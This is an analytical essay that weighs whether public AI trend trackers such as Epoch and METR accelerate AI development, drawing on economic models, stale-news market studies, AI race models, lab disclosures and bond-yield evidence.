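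Later work doesn't settle the argument. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's conclusions become much stronger if the central bank also acts on the economy directly. Trackers like Epoch and METR can't do that, so the result has little bearing on them. Svensson mentions an earlier paper by Angeletos and Pavan in which more public information helps because investments make each other more productive. This might describe AI quite well, since chips are worth more when there are power stations to run them.

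But the benefit in these models goes to the people making the decisions. If companies have been underestimating demand, an accurate public chart helps them build more, which counts as an improvement in these models. Someone who wants more time to make AI safe would consider it harmful, so showing that a tracker is accurate isn't enough to rebut the criticism that it accelerates AI development.

### Old news in the stock market

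The people in Morris and Shin's model are perfectly rational. Real investors sometimes also react to old information as if it were new.

The best-known case is EntreMed, a small biotechnology company that Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev studied in 2001. EntreMed's shares closed at about $12 on a Friday in May 1998. That Sunday, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about possible cancer drugs in which the company had an interest. The shares opened at $85 on Monday and closed near $52, about 330% above Friday's close. They closed above $30 over the next three weeks, and other biotechnology shares rose too. Yet *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times*, had reported the findings more than five months before the front-page story.

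The article didn't exactly repeat the earlier coverage, though. NASW (1998), the American association of science writers, traced that coverage back to the *Harvard Gazette* in February 1997 and asked why this article had so much more impact. The reasons it gave included the front-page position and an astonishing quote from the Nobel laureate James Watson. Watson's opinion was arguably new information, even though the experiments had already been reported. A trusted tracker that repeats what companies have said may also add information, because readers learn that somebody independent takes the claim seriously.

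Huberman and Regev's case is famous partly because it's extreme. Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, studied stale news more broadly, scoring each news story by how closely its text resembled the previous ten stories about the same firm. Share prices moved less on stale news than on fresh news, so investors could partly tell the difference. But the move on the day of a stale story tended to reverse over the following week, which suggests that some of it was a mistake. Individual investors traded more aggressively when news was stale, and the reversals were larger in shares they traded heavily.

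Professionals also mistake old news for new, especially when an article combines old facts from several places. In *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, Fedyk and Hodson (2019) asked 41 finance professionals to rate how new headlines about invented companies were on a seven-point scale. Headlines with new information averaged 4.52, recombinations of old facts 3.03, and simple reprints 2.61, although the researchers had made the recombinations and reprints equally old. Of the participants, 72% gave recombinations a higher average rating than reprints, and 19% did the opposite.

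Fedyk and Hodson then studied more than 17 million articles on the Bloomberg terminal from 2000 to 2014. They counted an article as old if at least 60% of its distinct words had appeared in the five most similar recent articles about the same firm. They called an old article a reprint if most of its repeated text appeared in a single earlier article, and a recombination otherwise. When 10% of a firm's news changed from reprints to recombinations, its share price moved by an extra 0.13 percentage points, up or down, on the next trading day. These larger moves were also more likely to reverse within a week. Investors' reactions to old news weakened over the years, but the gap between their reactions to recombinations and to reprints grew.

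Much of what Epoch publishes is a recombination in this sense. The ECI is one example, since some of the benchmark results behind it are public before Epoch uses them. Fedyk and Hodson mention a close parallel, the Leading Economic Indicator, which summarises already published statistics. Earlier researchers found that investors overreacted to it anyway, which makes it less likely that professional investors ignore a chart just because they could have found the data themselves. Such an index can still be useful, because combining scattered results can reveal a pattern that none of them shows alone.

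These studies are only weak evidence that publishing AI trend data would speed up AI development. An extra price move of 0.13 percentage points is small, and a move that reverses within a week will rarely change a company's plans. A higher share price also gives a company no money unless it sells shares or borrows against them. The risk is greater when people make commitments they can't quickly reverse, such as a five-year power contract or a large private funding round, which the stock-market studies didn't measure.

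### Knowing how close the rivals are

Public information could also make AI more dangerous without speeding up its development, by encouraging companies to cut corners on safety. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams race to build a powerful technology, and each can neglect safety to improve its chances of winning. Knowing the other teams' capabilities can increase the risk, because teams that learn they are nearly level may neglect safety to gain a small edge.

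Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built on this model and questioned two of its assumptions. One was that the most capable team always wins. Technological progress involves luck, so they added a measure called decisiveness, which is how much a lead in capability improves a team's chance of winning. If decisiveness is zero, every team has the same chance whatever it does.

In one simple formula with this property, a team's odds of winning equal the ratio of its capability to its rival's, raised to the power k. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two companies know they are equally capable. Either can cut corners to become 10% more capable, but if it wins after doing so, there is a 10% chance of an accident that destroys the prize. If both companies are careful, each has a 50% chance of getting the prize.

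With k = 1, a company that cuts corners alone raises its chance of winning to 52%, but the risk of an accident reduces its chance of getting the prize to 47%, so it's better off being careful. With k = 10, its chance of winning rises to 72% and its chance of getting the prize is 65%, so both companies want to cut corners. If both do, neither gains an advantage, and each has a 45% chance of getting the prize, which is worse than if both had been careful. If one company instead had twice the capability of the other, it would already be almost certain to win and would have no reason to cut corners.

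Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which capabilities are public, each team knows only its own, or nobody knows any of them. If the race isn't very decisive, it is safe in all three cases, because a small edge isn't worth risking an accident. As decisiveness rises, private knowledge is at first the most dangerous, because a team that can't see its rivals' capabilities may wrongly believe it is behind and take risks to catch up. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only when the race is highly decisive.

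They also questioned the assumption that only the winner's behaviour affects the risk of an accident. In their version, the losing team's safety effort can affect it too. This makes less capable teams more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose. But each team gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it has more reason to leave safety to the others. The second effect is stronger, so the overall risk goes up.

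Emery-Xu and colleagues support their view by pointing out that leading AI laboratories regularly publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety. This evidence is fairly weak, since the laboratories might invest much more in safety if they weren't competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

In both models, capability means how well placed a team is to win the race, which depends on things like unreleased AI models, research ideas, staff and computing power. Benchmark measures such as METR's time horizons and the ECI mainly show how good a company's released models are, which may be a poor guide to what it is developing now. METR's estimates are also unreliable at the top of their range, where the closest rivals are likely to be. Epoch's figures on chips and data centres may be better evidence of a company's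 position, because computing power limits what it can build next, but they don't show how well the company will use its computing power.

Even an imperfect chart can matter if every company knows that its rivals and their investors are looking at it. Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the ECI equals about four months of progress at the recent rate. If a four-month lead can easily change hands, the race isn't very decisive, and Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that showing everyone the gap is safer than leaving them to guess. If AI becomes able to do most AI research, a four-month lead could be enough to win, and the same chart might then give both companies a reason to cut corners.

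## Do AI laboratories already have the information?

A leading AI laboratory has nearly all the information a public tracker could provide about its own models, and usually has it months earlier. It knows less about its rivals and the industry as a whole. Laboratories also pay outsiders for research they could probably do themselves, so their inside knowledge isn't enough to show that outside research is useless to them.

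### What laboratories know about themselves

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, describes a model that had finished training in August 2022. OpenAI therefore had about seven months with it before the public did. It also knew roughly how good the model would be before training ended. It had trained much smaller models, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted this curve to their results:

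L(C) = aC^b + c

In the formula L = aC^b + c, L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and C is the training compute. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose GPT-4's compute is 1 and fitting the curve to small runs gives a = 0.3, b = −0.1 and c = 1. A model with a ten-thousandth of the compute has a loss of 1.75, and the curve predicts a loss of 1.3 for GPT-4. OpenAI's real prediction was accurate. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, although it said some abilities remained hard to predict.

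In the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. Epoch later estimated the compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations. OpenAI already had the exact figure and the scaling curve, which is much more useful for deciding what to train next.

Three years later, outsiders still depend on what the companies choose to disclose. In April 2026 Anthropic reported test results for Claude Mythos, a model it didn't plan to release publicly. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*, notes that the exception was a multilingual knowledge test, on which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same. METR added its estimate for an early version of the model to its public chart about a month after Anthropic reported its results.

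Laboratories can also see what happens when people use their models for real work. Anthropic has studied how complex its users' tasks are, how much autonomy they give Claude and how often it succeeds. It publishes some of these data, but it can examine them in more detail and at any time. It also knows what slows its own research, which an outside chart of coding ability wouldn't show. People at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude can write it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

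Both of the leading companies now measure how much of their own research AI can do. On Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI said in September that its agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. These figures are much more relevant than a benchmark score to a laboratory planning its next year.

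The laboratories' private data may not be very accurate, though. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its index. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report from February, criticises the company's reliance on a staff survey because people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but people may be just as bad at judging newer ones. A laboratory with plenty of private data can still learn something from a careful outsider.

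### What laboratories don't know about each other

Private data also help much less with questions about the whole industry. In 2018 OpenAI published an analysis which found that the compute used for the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Some people extrapolated this trend to training runs costing $1 trillion by 2025, and predicted that progress would have to stall before then. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and several colleagues, some of whom went on to found Epoch, compiled a larger dataset and found doubling times of roughly six to ten months, or growth of between 2.3-fold and fourfold a year. OpenAI had misjudged the trend across the field even though it knew what its own models had cost.

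Rivals' unreleased models are even harder to assess. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects Anthropic's best internal models to speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do. A reader questioned this because OpenAI's public models had seemed better to him at difficult programming and mathematics. Neither could settle the question from released models, and a rival laboratory would have much the same problem. Staff who change jobs and investors who talk to several companies presumably pass on some information, but nobody has measured how much.

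Epoch's satellite work, which covers rivals' data centres, is therefore a more plausible source of acceleration than METR's charts of released models. But a laboratory with a budget in the tens of billions of dollars could easily afford to hire analysts to look at the same images.

### Why laboratories pay for outside work

Epoch AI (2026) lists 13 commissioned projects and consultations in its review of the previous year, including several for AI companies. Google DeepMind paid for *AI in 2030*, a report that extrapolates the growth of computing power, electricity and training data to the end of the decade. Epoch examined the potential bottlenecks and thought each could probably be overcome. It then projected what continued progress would mean for software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction.

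DeepMind surely has people who could have made these projections. It may have wanted data on other companies, a check on its own views, or a respectable public document that it hadn't written itself. The last seems at least as likely as the first two, since it chose an organisation that publishes its work. Such a report could inform decisions about how much computing power to buy, but there is no evidence that this one did.

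A paying client also gets the results whether or not anyone publishes them, so any help *AI in 2030* gave DeepMind didn't depend on its publication. Publishing it could only affect others, including DeepMind's competitors. Critics who object to Epoch informing laboratories should distinguish its public charts from its private consulting, because stopping one wouldn't stop the other.

The evidence of use is better for the "Rosetta Stone" method, which DeepMind commissioned and its researchers developed with Epoch. Epoch later based the ECI on this method of combining benchmarks. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, told Epoch that DeepMind applies the method to its internal models and that it "supports a wide variety of decision-making". He said DeepMind was also trying to extend it to forecast dangerous capabilities, though he wasn't sure DeepMind would use the forecasts.

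Forecasting dangerous capabilities is safety work, but "a wide variety of decision-making" is vaguer and could easily include decisions about which training methods to pursue. A safety team can use a score to see that a model is approaching a threshold, and a research manager can use the same score to see that a new technique worked. Epoch collected Shah's comment in a survey of how its work had helped people, so it was unlikely to hear from anyone who found the method useless. Still, he describes a specific use inside a leading laboratory, which critics and defenders usually don't.

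FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, is the clearest case of a tracker supplying something a laboratory could use in capability research. OpenAI also used it for publicity, advertising a score of about 25% when it announced its o3 model in December 2024. Other models then scored below 2%. Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April and measured about 10%, though the model's settings and the set of problems differed.

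The hardest part of the benchmark, Tier 4, is probably less useful for research than its reputation suggests. It has 50 problems, of which 2 are public and 20 belong to a private holdout set, leaving 28. If a model can solve 35% of problems like these, its score on 28 of them will typically vary by about 9 percentage points depending on which problems are chosen. That variation could easily hide a modest improvement, although comparing two models on the same problems reduces it. By January 2026, all the models tested had together solved only 17 of the 48 non-public problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of them, so Tier 4 can no longer guide further work on that model.

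DeepMind and xAI also commissioned Epoch to study the mathematical abilities of their Gemini Deep Think and Grok 4 models. Both companies can run mathematics tests themselves. They may have learned something from Epoch's detailed account of the models' mistakes, but they probably paid mainly for the advertising value of an independent report.

Anthropic uses time horizons mainly to interpret its results for the public. In the report on its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic finds that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, and compares this result with METR's published work. In its June 2026 essay on AI systems that build their successors, Anthropic also uses the public time-horizon trend to argue for a verifiable way to slow or pause frontier AI development worldwide.

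METR's review of the Anthropic risk report comes closest to a direct effect on a safety document. METR based its review partly on changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely. This objection identified a gap in the reasoning and required no data that Anthropic lacked.

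### Has someone at the laboratory already thought of it?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, has set out the strongest version of the view that outsiders can't tell AI laboratories anything new. On this view, the laboratories are billion-dollar companies with world-class researchers and many unpublished results. They have already thought of any idea an outsider might have, and either tested it or assigned a team to it. Outsiders' theories are also probably wrong, and hardly anyone will read them.

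Ruthenis calls this the extremist position and replies that people have no reason to publish an idea that is probably wrong or that nobody will read. Posting an idea is only worthwhile if it's right and people act on it, so its author should consider the harm it could do in that case. He also expects future AI models to search vast amounts of old text for overlooked ideas, so being ignored today may not be much protection.

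Ruthenis's best reply is that public discussion can change what researchers pay attention to. A laboratory can pursue only so many projects at full strength, and its staff may share the same assumptions about which ones are promising. Whole research fields also follow fashions, and experts get tunnel vision. Researchers may know about a dozen weaknesses in their models but be working hard on only three. If many people on social media start discussing a fourth, such as models' inability to keep learning after training, a few researchers may move to it. Each post would have a tiny effect, but many posts together could have a larger one. The most important step in this argument is that laboratories respond to social media, and his evidence for it is weak. He cites a remark he had heard that OpenAI pays a lot of attention to Twitter.

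A commenter in another LessWrong discussion described an idea that professionals took years to try. Around 2014 he thought that image-processing methods should also work on music, because a chart of a song's frequencies is basically a picture. The first similar paper he knew of came out in 2018. He admitted that the idea might not have been very good, and that researchers with large music libraries may have avoided it for fear of upsetting record companies.

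Ruthenis also argues that people who think the laboratories are making a terrible mistake must believe they understand AI better than the laboratories do in some respect, and so should expect to have some better ideas about how to build it. This argument is much less convincing, because a safety inspector can be right that a factory is dangerous without knowing how to make it produce more.

He was writing about speculation on what language models lack, and most trend data are less specific than that. An engineer can't learn what to fix from a chart of rising scores. Detailed reports of failure are more specific, such as METR's finding that models did badly on work that required judgement. Ruthenis points out that bad news can also speed up AI development. If language models were a dead end and the laboratories refused to see it, anyone who convinced them would save them years.

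The same distinction applies to forecasts. A laboratory gets no technical help from a forecast that powerful AI is likely by 2030, but it might get some if the forecast gives as its reason that two particular techniques will work well together. Commenters on LessWrong have suggested that forecasters could publish their probabilities and general reasoning but keep the technical reasons private, though this would make the forecasts harder to check.

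### Two tests: inference compute and Chinchilla

Some of Epoch's research is more technical than a trend chart, so it is a harder test of the claim that laboratories already have the information. In late July 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch examined the trade-off between training compute and inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer. For example, a developer can have a model write many answers and pick the best one. They found that such methods often let a developer use about a tenth of the training compute in exchange for ten times as much compute per answer, or somewhat more. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced o1, which did better the more compute it used before answering, and the rest of the industry followed.

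OpenAI had published on the subject in 2021, so it did not get the idea from Epoch's report. It had a model write many solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a second model to choose between them, which helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem in 2022. In May 2023 OpenAI described a system that chose from as many as 1,860 solutions to each problem. A few weeks before Epoch's report, Noam Brown, known for poker programs that compute at length before acting, announced that he had joined OpenAI to make such methods general. He thought they would be worthwhile even if answers cost a thousand times more.

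Evidence of this kind is rarely clearer. Epoch's report is very unlikely to have brought o1 forward by even a week, because OpenAI already had the idea, the results and a researcher assigned to it. Epoch took much of its material from the laboratories and added a common scale and a discussion of the implications for AI governance. A smaller developer that hadn't followed the literature could have learned something from the report. It may also have made the subject a little more fashionable, which would worry Ruthenis.

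The second case is odder, because Epoch found a mistake in a laboratory's own work. DeepMind's 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla estimated how developers should divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training text. One of its three methods fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. Training costs about 6ND operations. For a fixed budget, loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because at that point shifting a little more of the budget either way no longer helps.

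In April 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch reconstructed DeepMind's data from the graphs in its paper, fitted the formula again and got quite different constants. They also noticed that error margins as narrow as DeepMind's would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The table applies both sets of published constants to Chinchilla's compute budget.

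| Fit | α | β | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | about 90 |
| Epoch, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | about 18 |

The ratio of 90 is sensitive to DeepMind's rounding of its constants, but more precise values still give a ratio well above 20. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too early.

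So an error in one of the field's best-known results, from a leading laboratory, went uncorrected for two years until outsiders found it. The error probably did DeepMind little harm. Its other two methods had given the right answer, and it had trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Other large laboratories could run their own experiments. By 2024 they also had good reason to depart from the formula, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. In April 2024, Meta released an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

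The correction most helped academics, forecasters and small developers who had copied the formula because they couldn't afford their own experiments. Ruthenis is right that laboratories make mistakes and overlook things, but in both of these cases the public work arrived after the best-informed laboratories no longer needed it.

### Did public talk of scaling influence OpenAI?

In the late 2010s, few researchers believed that simply making language models larger would produce very capable AI. OpenAI bet that it would, and built GPT-3. The most serious historical accusation came from a LessWrong commenter in 2021, who argued that public discussion of short AI timelines had some effect on research into scaling, and that this research encouraged OpenAI to scale up aggressively. He thought this had accelerated progress "by a decent amount", though not a huge one, and still believed that public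 discussion had done more good than harm.

He supported this by saying that many important people in AI read LessWrong and related writing, but he named no researcher who had changed course because of it. Other accounts, which are also recollections but give names and dates, suggest that the idea came from inside the industry. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who argued early for the importance of scale, lists OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among the idea's few proponents. Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's early work on large language models, has said that he first noticed steady gains from scale while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu in 2014.

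Some people kept quiet because they feared this kind of influence. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* includes an account of a private talk in which roughly two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. Their caution shows how seriously some well-connected people took the risk, but it isn't evidence of whether they were right.

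The best-documented test came in July 2020, when Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, posted *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong. He used "overhang" to mean that companies could already have built far more powerful AI but hadn't realised it. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing power and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so any of them could have spent $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger. Jones expected GPT-3 to prompt projects on that scale within months.

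Jones's essay can't have influenced the decision to build GPT-3. Gwern (2022) recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that OpenAI had put the GPT-3 paper online two months earlier, on 28 May, to a mostly scornful reception. The essay could only have influenced OpenAI's later plans, or its competitors.

One commenter asked why Google hadn't already trained such a model, since it had invented the underlying technology. Gwern answered that Google's researchers didn't believe in scale the way OpenAI's did. In his view, Google Brain was too focused on practical products, and DeepMind thought it would have to recreate the brain piece by piece. They had the money and the published results but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He was judging from outside the companies, but his explanation fits what they did.

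Another commenter worried that Gwern's answer was in effect a persuasive essay on why other companies should compete with OpenAI. Jones replied that executives would hardly need a forum post to make them ask why a competitor had something they didn't. Someone else pointed out that car executives could have asked the same question about electric cars for 15 years, yet had been slow to act. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, considered the risk before promoting the essay to more readers, and decided that promoting it would add little risk. The essay was already popular elsewhere, and the technology site Slashdot also carried Jones's argument.

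Nine months later, nobody had announced anything close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute. Jones called his own post "shrill" and said that persuading the people who controlled budgets was apparently much harder than he had thought. By 2022, Gwern thought that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved enormously towards scaling, and he attributed this to the results that kept coming in. *Just pivot to AI* claims that scaling was effectively a secret until ChatGPT, despite the public evidence.

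This episode supports Ruthenis in showing that rich, expert companies can fail to act on a fact available to them. It also counts against him, because they still didn't hurry when an outsider pointed out the fact loudly and publicly. They were persuaded by a competitor's working product, which trackers don't provide.

### Followers may learn more than leaders

Google had all the resources of a leader in 2020 but still had to catch up on scaling. Most followers have fewer researchers and chips, so they can learn more from an outside source. If, for example, a leading laboratory already has 95% of what a tracker publishes and a smaller developer has 70%, then 5% is new to the laboratory and 30%, six times as much, is new to the smaller developer.

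The leading AI developers aren't far ahead of their competitors on public measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from the Arena leaderboard, on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, OpenAI 1,481 and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1,424. The scores use the chess rating scale, so a 79-point lead means voters would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's in about 61% of comparisons. The leaderboard can't measure how far ahead the leaders' unreleased models are.

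A follower can benefit from a leader in at least three ways: it can learn which research is worth pursuing, use the leader's success to raise money, or train its own model on the leader's answers (distillation). Trackers play no part in distillation, and their scores give only a vague idea of what to research. They could well help a follower raise money, because a small company can show investors a chart of how quickly others closed the gap.

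Followers also copy what leaders do, sometimes for bad reasons. The American government justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, but the calculations didn't support this. According to a LessWrong commenter, the Soviets assumed that the Americans must have a secret use for it, and built a copy to be ready. Similarly, if a tracker reveals an unexpectedly large data centre, a rival could assume that the data centre's owner knows something and order more chips, even if the owner has made a mistake.

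Helping followers doesn't necessarily make the most capable AI arrive sooner. If a company that is nine months behind closes three months of the gap, the first very powerful system still arrives at the same time, unless the leader notices and speeds up, which could easily happen. Having more companies with dangerous technology would also be a problem in itself. But public trend data probably has very little direct effect on the leaders, whose progress mostly determines when the first very powerful system arrives.

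## Do investors already have the information?

The venture capitalists Pat Grady and Sonya Huang announced in Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* (14 January 2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. They use the term for AI that can "figure things out", whereas many people use it for AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. They think agents that keep working on one task for a long time already qualify. They call the performance of these agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cite METR's time horizon as evidence for it.

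Sequoia didn't need METR to tell it that agents were improving, because it can ask many insiders what is coming next. Few investors have that much access. Grady and Huang thank ten people for reviewing drafts, and at least five of them worked at leading laboratories: Noam Brown, Isa Fulford and Nick Turley at OpenAI, and Sholto Douglas and Ben Mann at Anthropic. Three months later, according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026*, the firm gathered more than 150 founders and researchers in San Francisco, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Boris Cherny of Anthropic.

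Their forecast still used an old doubling time. They assume that agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes, that this doubles every seven months, and that it will reach a full day by 2028. Going from half an hour to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, or 28 months, which gives May 2028. Two weeks after the essay, METR published new measurements in which the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, four doublings take 524 days, which gives June 2027. The table applies both rates to the essay's later milestones as well, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

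| Length of task | Sequoia's date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 2028 | May 2028 | June 2027 |
| One year | 2034 | January 2033 | April 2030 |
| One century | 2037 | November 2036 | September 2032 |

The last row requires agents to improve 400,000-fold, so nobody should take either date very seriously.

The faster pace was public before METR's update. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR said in its original report that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, though it had only six data points. Grady and Huang may have preferred the more cautious figure. They may also have been thinking of reliability. They give no success rate, but half an hour was close to METR's 80% horizon for the best models of late 2025, and a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had returned to its older,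 slower pace. In May 2026, however, the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at only 4.2 months. A month after the essay came out, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours at METR's usual 50% success rate.

Sequoia's partners had access to insiders and clearly believed progress was fast, yet they used a public chart to persuade founders, who couldn't have checked private remarks from OpenAI researchers. The essay also suggests that knowing insiders doesn't keep an investor up to date on every number. An 11-month difference could matter a lot to a start-up with 18 months of cash and a product that needs agents to work all day. But Grady and Huang don't say METR changed any of their investments, and they could have written much the same essay without the chart.

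### Investors who pay for advice

Sequoia had also paid the tracker Epoch AI for advice. Epoch lists the firm among its consulting clients for 2025, along with Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds. Neither firm can have paid much by its own standards, since Epoch raised only $10.3 million from all its donors and collaborators that year. Epoch plans to keep advising investors.

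Sequoia probably wouldn't pay for something it could learn by calling its contacts, so the purchase is decent evidence that Epoch knew something Sequoia's staff didn't, or could explain it better than they could. Both clients could also afford their own research teams. If they still found Epoch worth paying for, a small fund with no analysts probably has much more to learn from it.

However, Sequoia may have paid for answers to questions Epoch had published nothing about. Or it may have wanted an independent check on a view it already held, or a chance to question the people who made the charts. A client like this would presumably still buy advice if Epoch stopped publishing, and might buy more because it could no longer read the charts for free. So free charts probably make the most difference to investors who would never hire Epoch.

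### Do interest rates contain the forecasts?

If investors have the forecasts and believe them, bond prices should reflect this. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post in January 2023, and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They start from a standard rule in economics:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the growth rate of the economy. ρ measures how much people prefer having things now to having them later, partly because they might not live to enjoy them later. σ measures how much people want to even out their consumption over time. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Both expectations should therefore raise long-term real rates.

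With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. Even a small chance of very fast growth should visibly raise the rate. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of 30% growth next year and a 90% chance of 2% growth. Under the same assumptions, they would pay (1/1.01) × (0.9/1.02 + 0.1/1.30) = $0.95 today for a guaranteed, inflation-adjusted dollar in a year. That is a real interest rate of about 5.3%, compared with 3.0% if they were sure of 2% growth.

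Actual rates were much lower. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6% and had been below zero that March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was much further off than many people in their circle believed, or bond investors were badly wrong. They thought that if investors were wrong, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in American government bonds alone.

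Interest rates could be low because investors have never seen a forecast of powerful AI, or because they have read one and think it's wrong. Rates could even be low if investors believe the forecast. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the economist Caleb Maresca, who built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% but pushes the safe interest rate close to zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, because everyone else then has more reason to want safe ones. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found the opposite, with rates rising before the technology arrives. If whether AI raises or lowers rates depends this much on the model, low rates in 2022 are only weak evidence of what investors believed.

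Real rates have since gone up, but AI doesn't seem to have caused the increase. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studied the natural rate, roughly the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around major AI releases, however, all four estimates in the study fell, by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points each. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise. Investors could still have come to accept the AI forecasts on days when no major model came out.

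### Bond yields around model releases

The direct evidence that bond investors react to AI comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

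Andrews and Farboodi used a public forecast to separate good news about AI progress from bad. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, the median date for AGI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this extreme would occur less than 1% of the time if release dates were random within each year. A second test, which allows for one laboratory's release prompting another's, gives 3%. With a 30-day window, the first test gives 4% and the second 12%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

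Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that laboratories often let outsiders try a model early, and that METR had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model, so investors can't have been reacting to its published result. If the pattern is real, some investors learned about AI progress well before it could appear in public trackers.

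There is some reason to doubt this pattern, though. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI laboratories use, behaved much the same around these releases as around randomly chosen dates. It would be odd for news to leak to government bond traders but not to Nvidia traders. The laboratories also released models so often in 2025 that many of the windows overlap, which makes it hard to separate market moves around one release from those around the next.

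The yields also moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues would predict. In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi's results mean that an average AI model release lowered the consumption growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as a catastrophe or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither change is an obvious response to a better AI model.

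Hanno Lustig and his coauthors, Kung and Paron, offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*: AI will make the American government better able to pay its debts. They cite official estimates that if productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue while its mandatory spending would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, and they calculate that an extra 0.1 points would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt. They say yields would fall by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced this in, but elsewhere in the article they say about one point. A reader asked how they could know either figure without knowing how much the market had already priced in.

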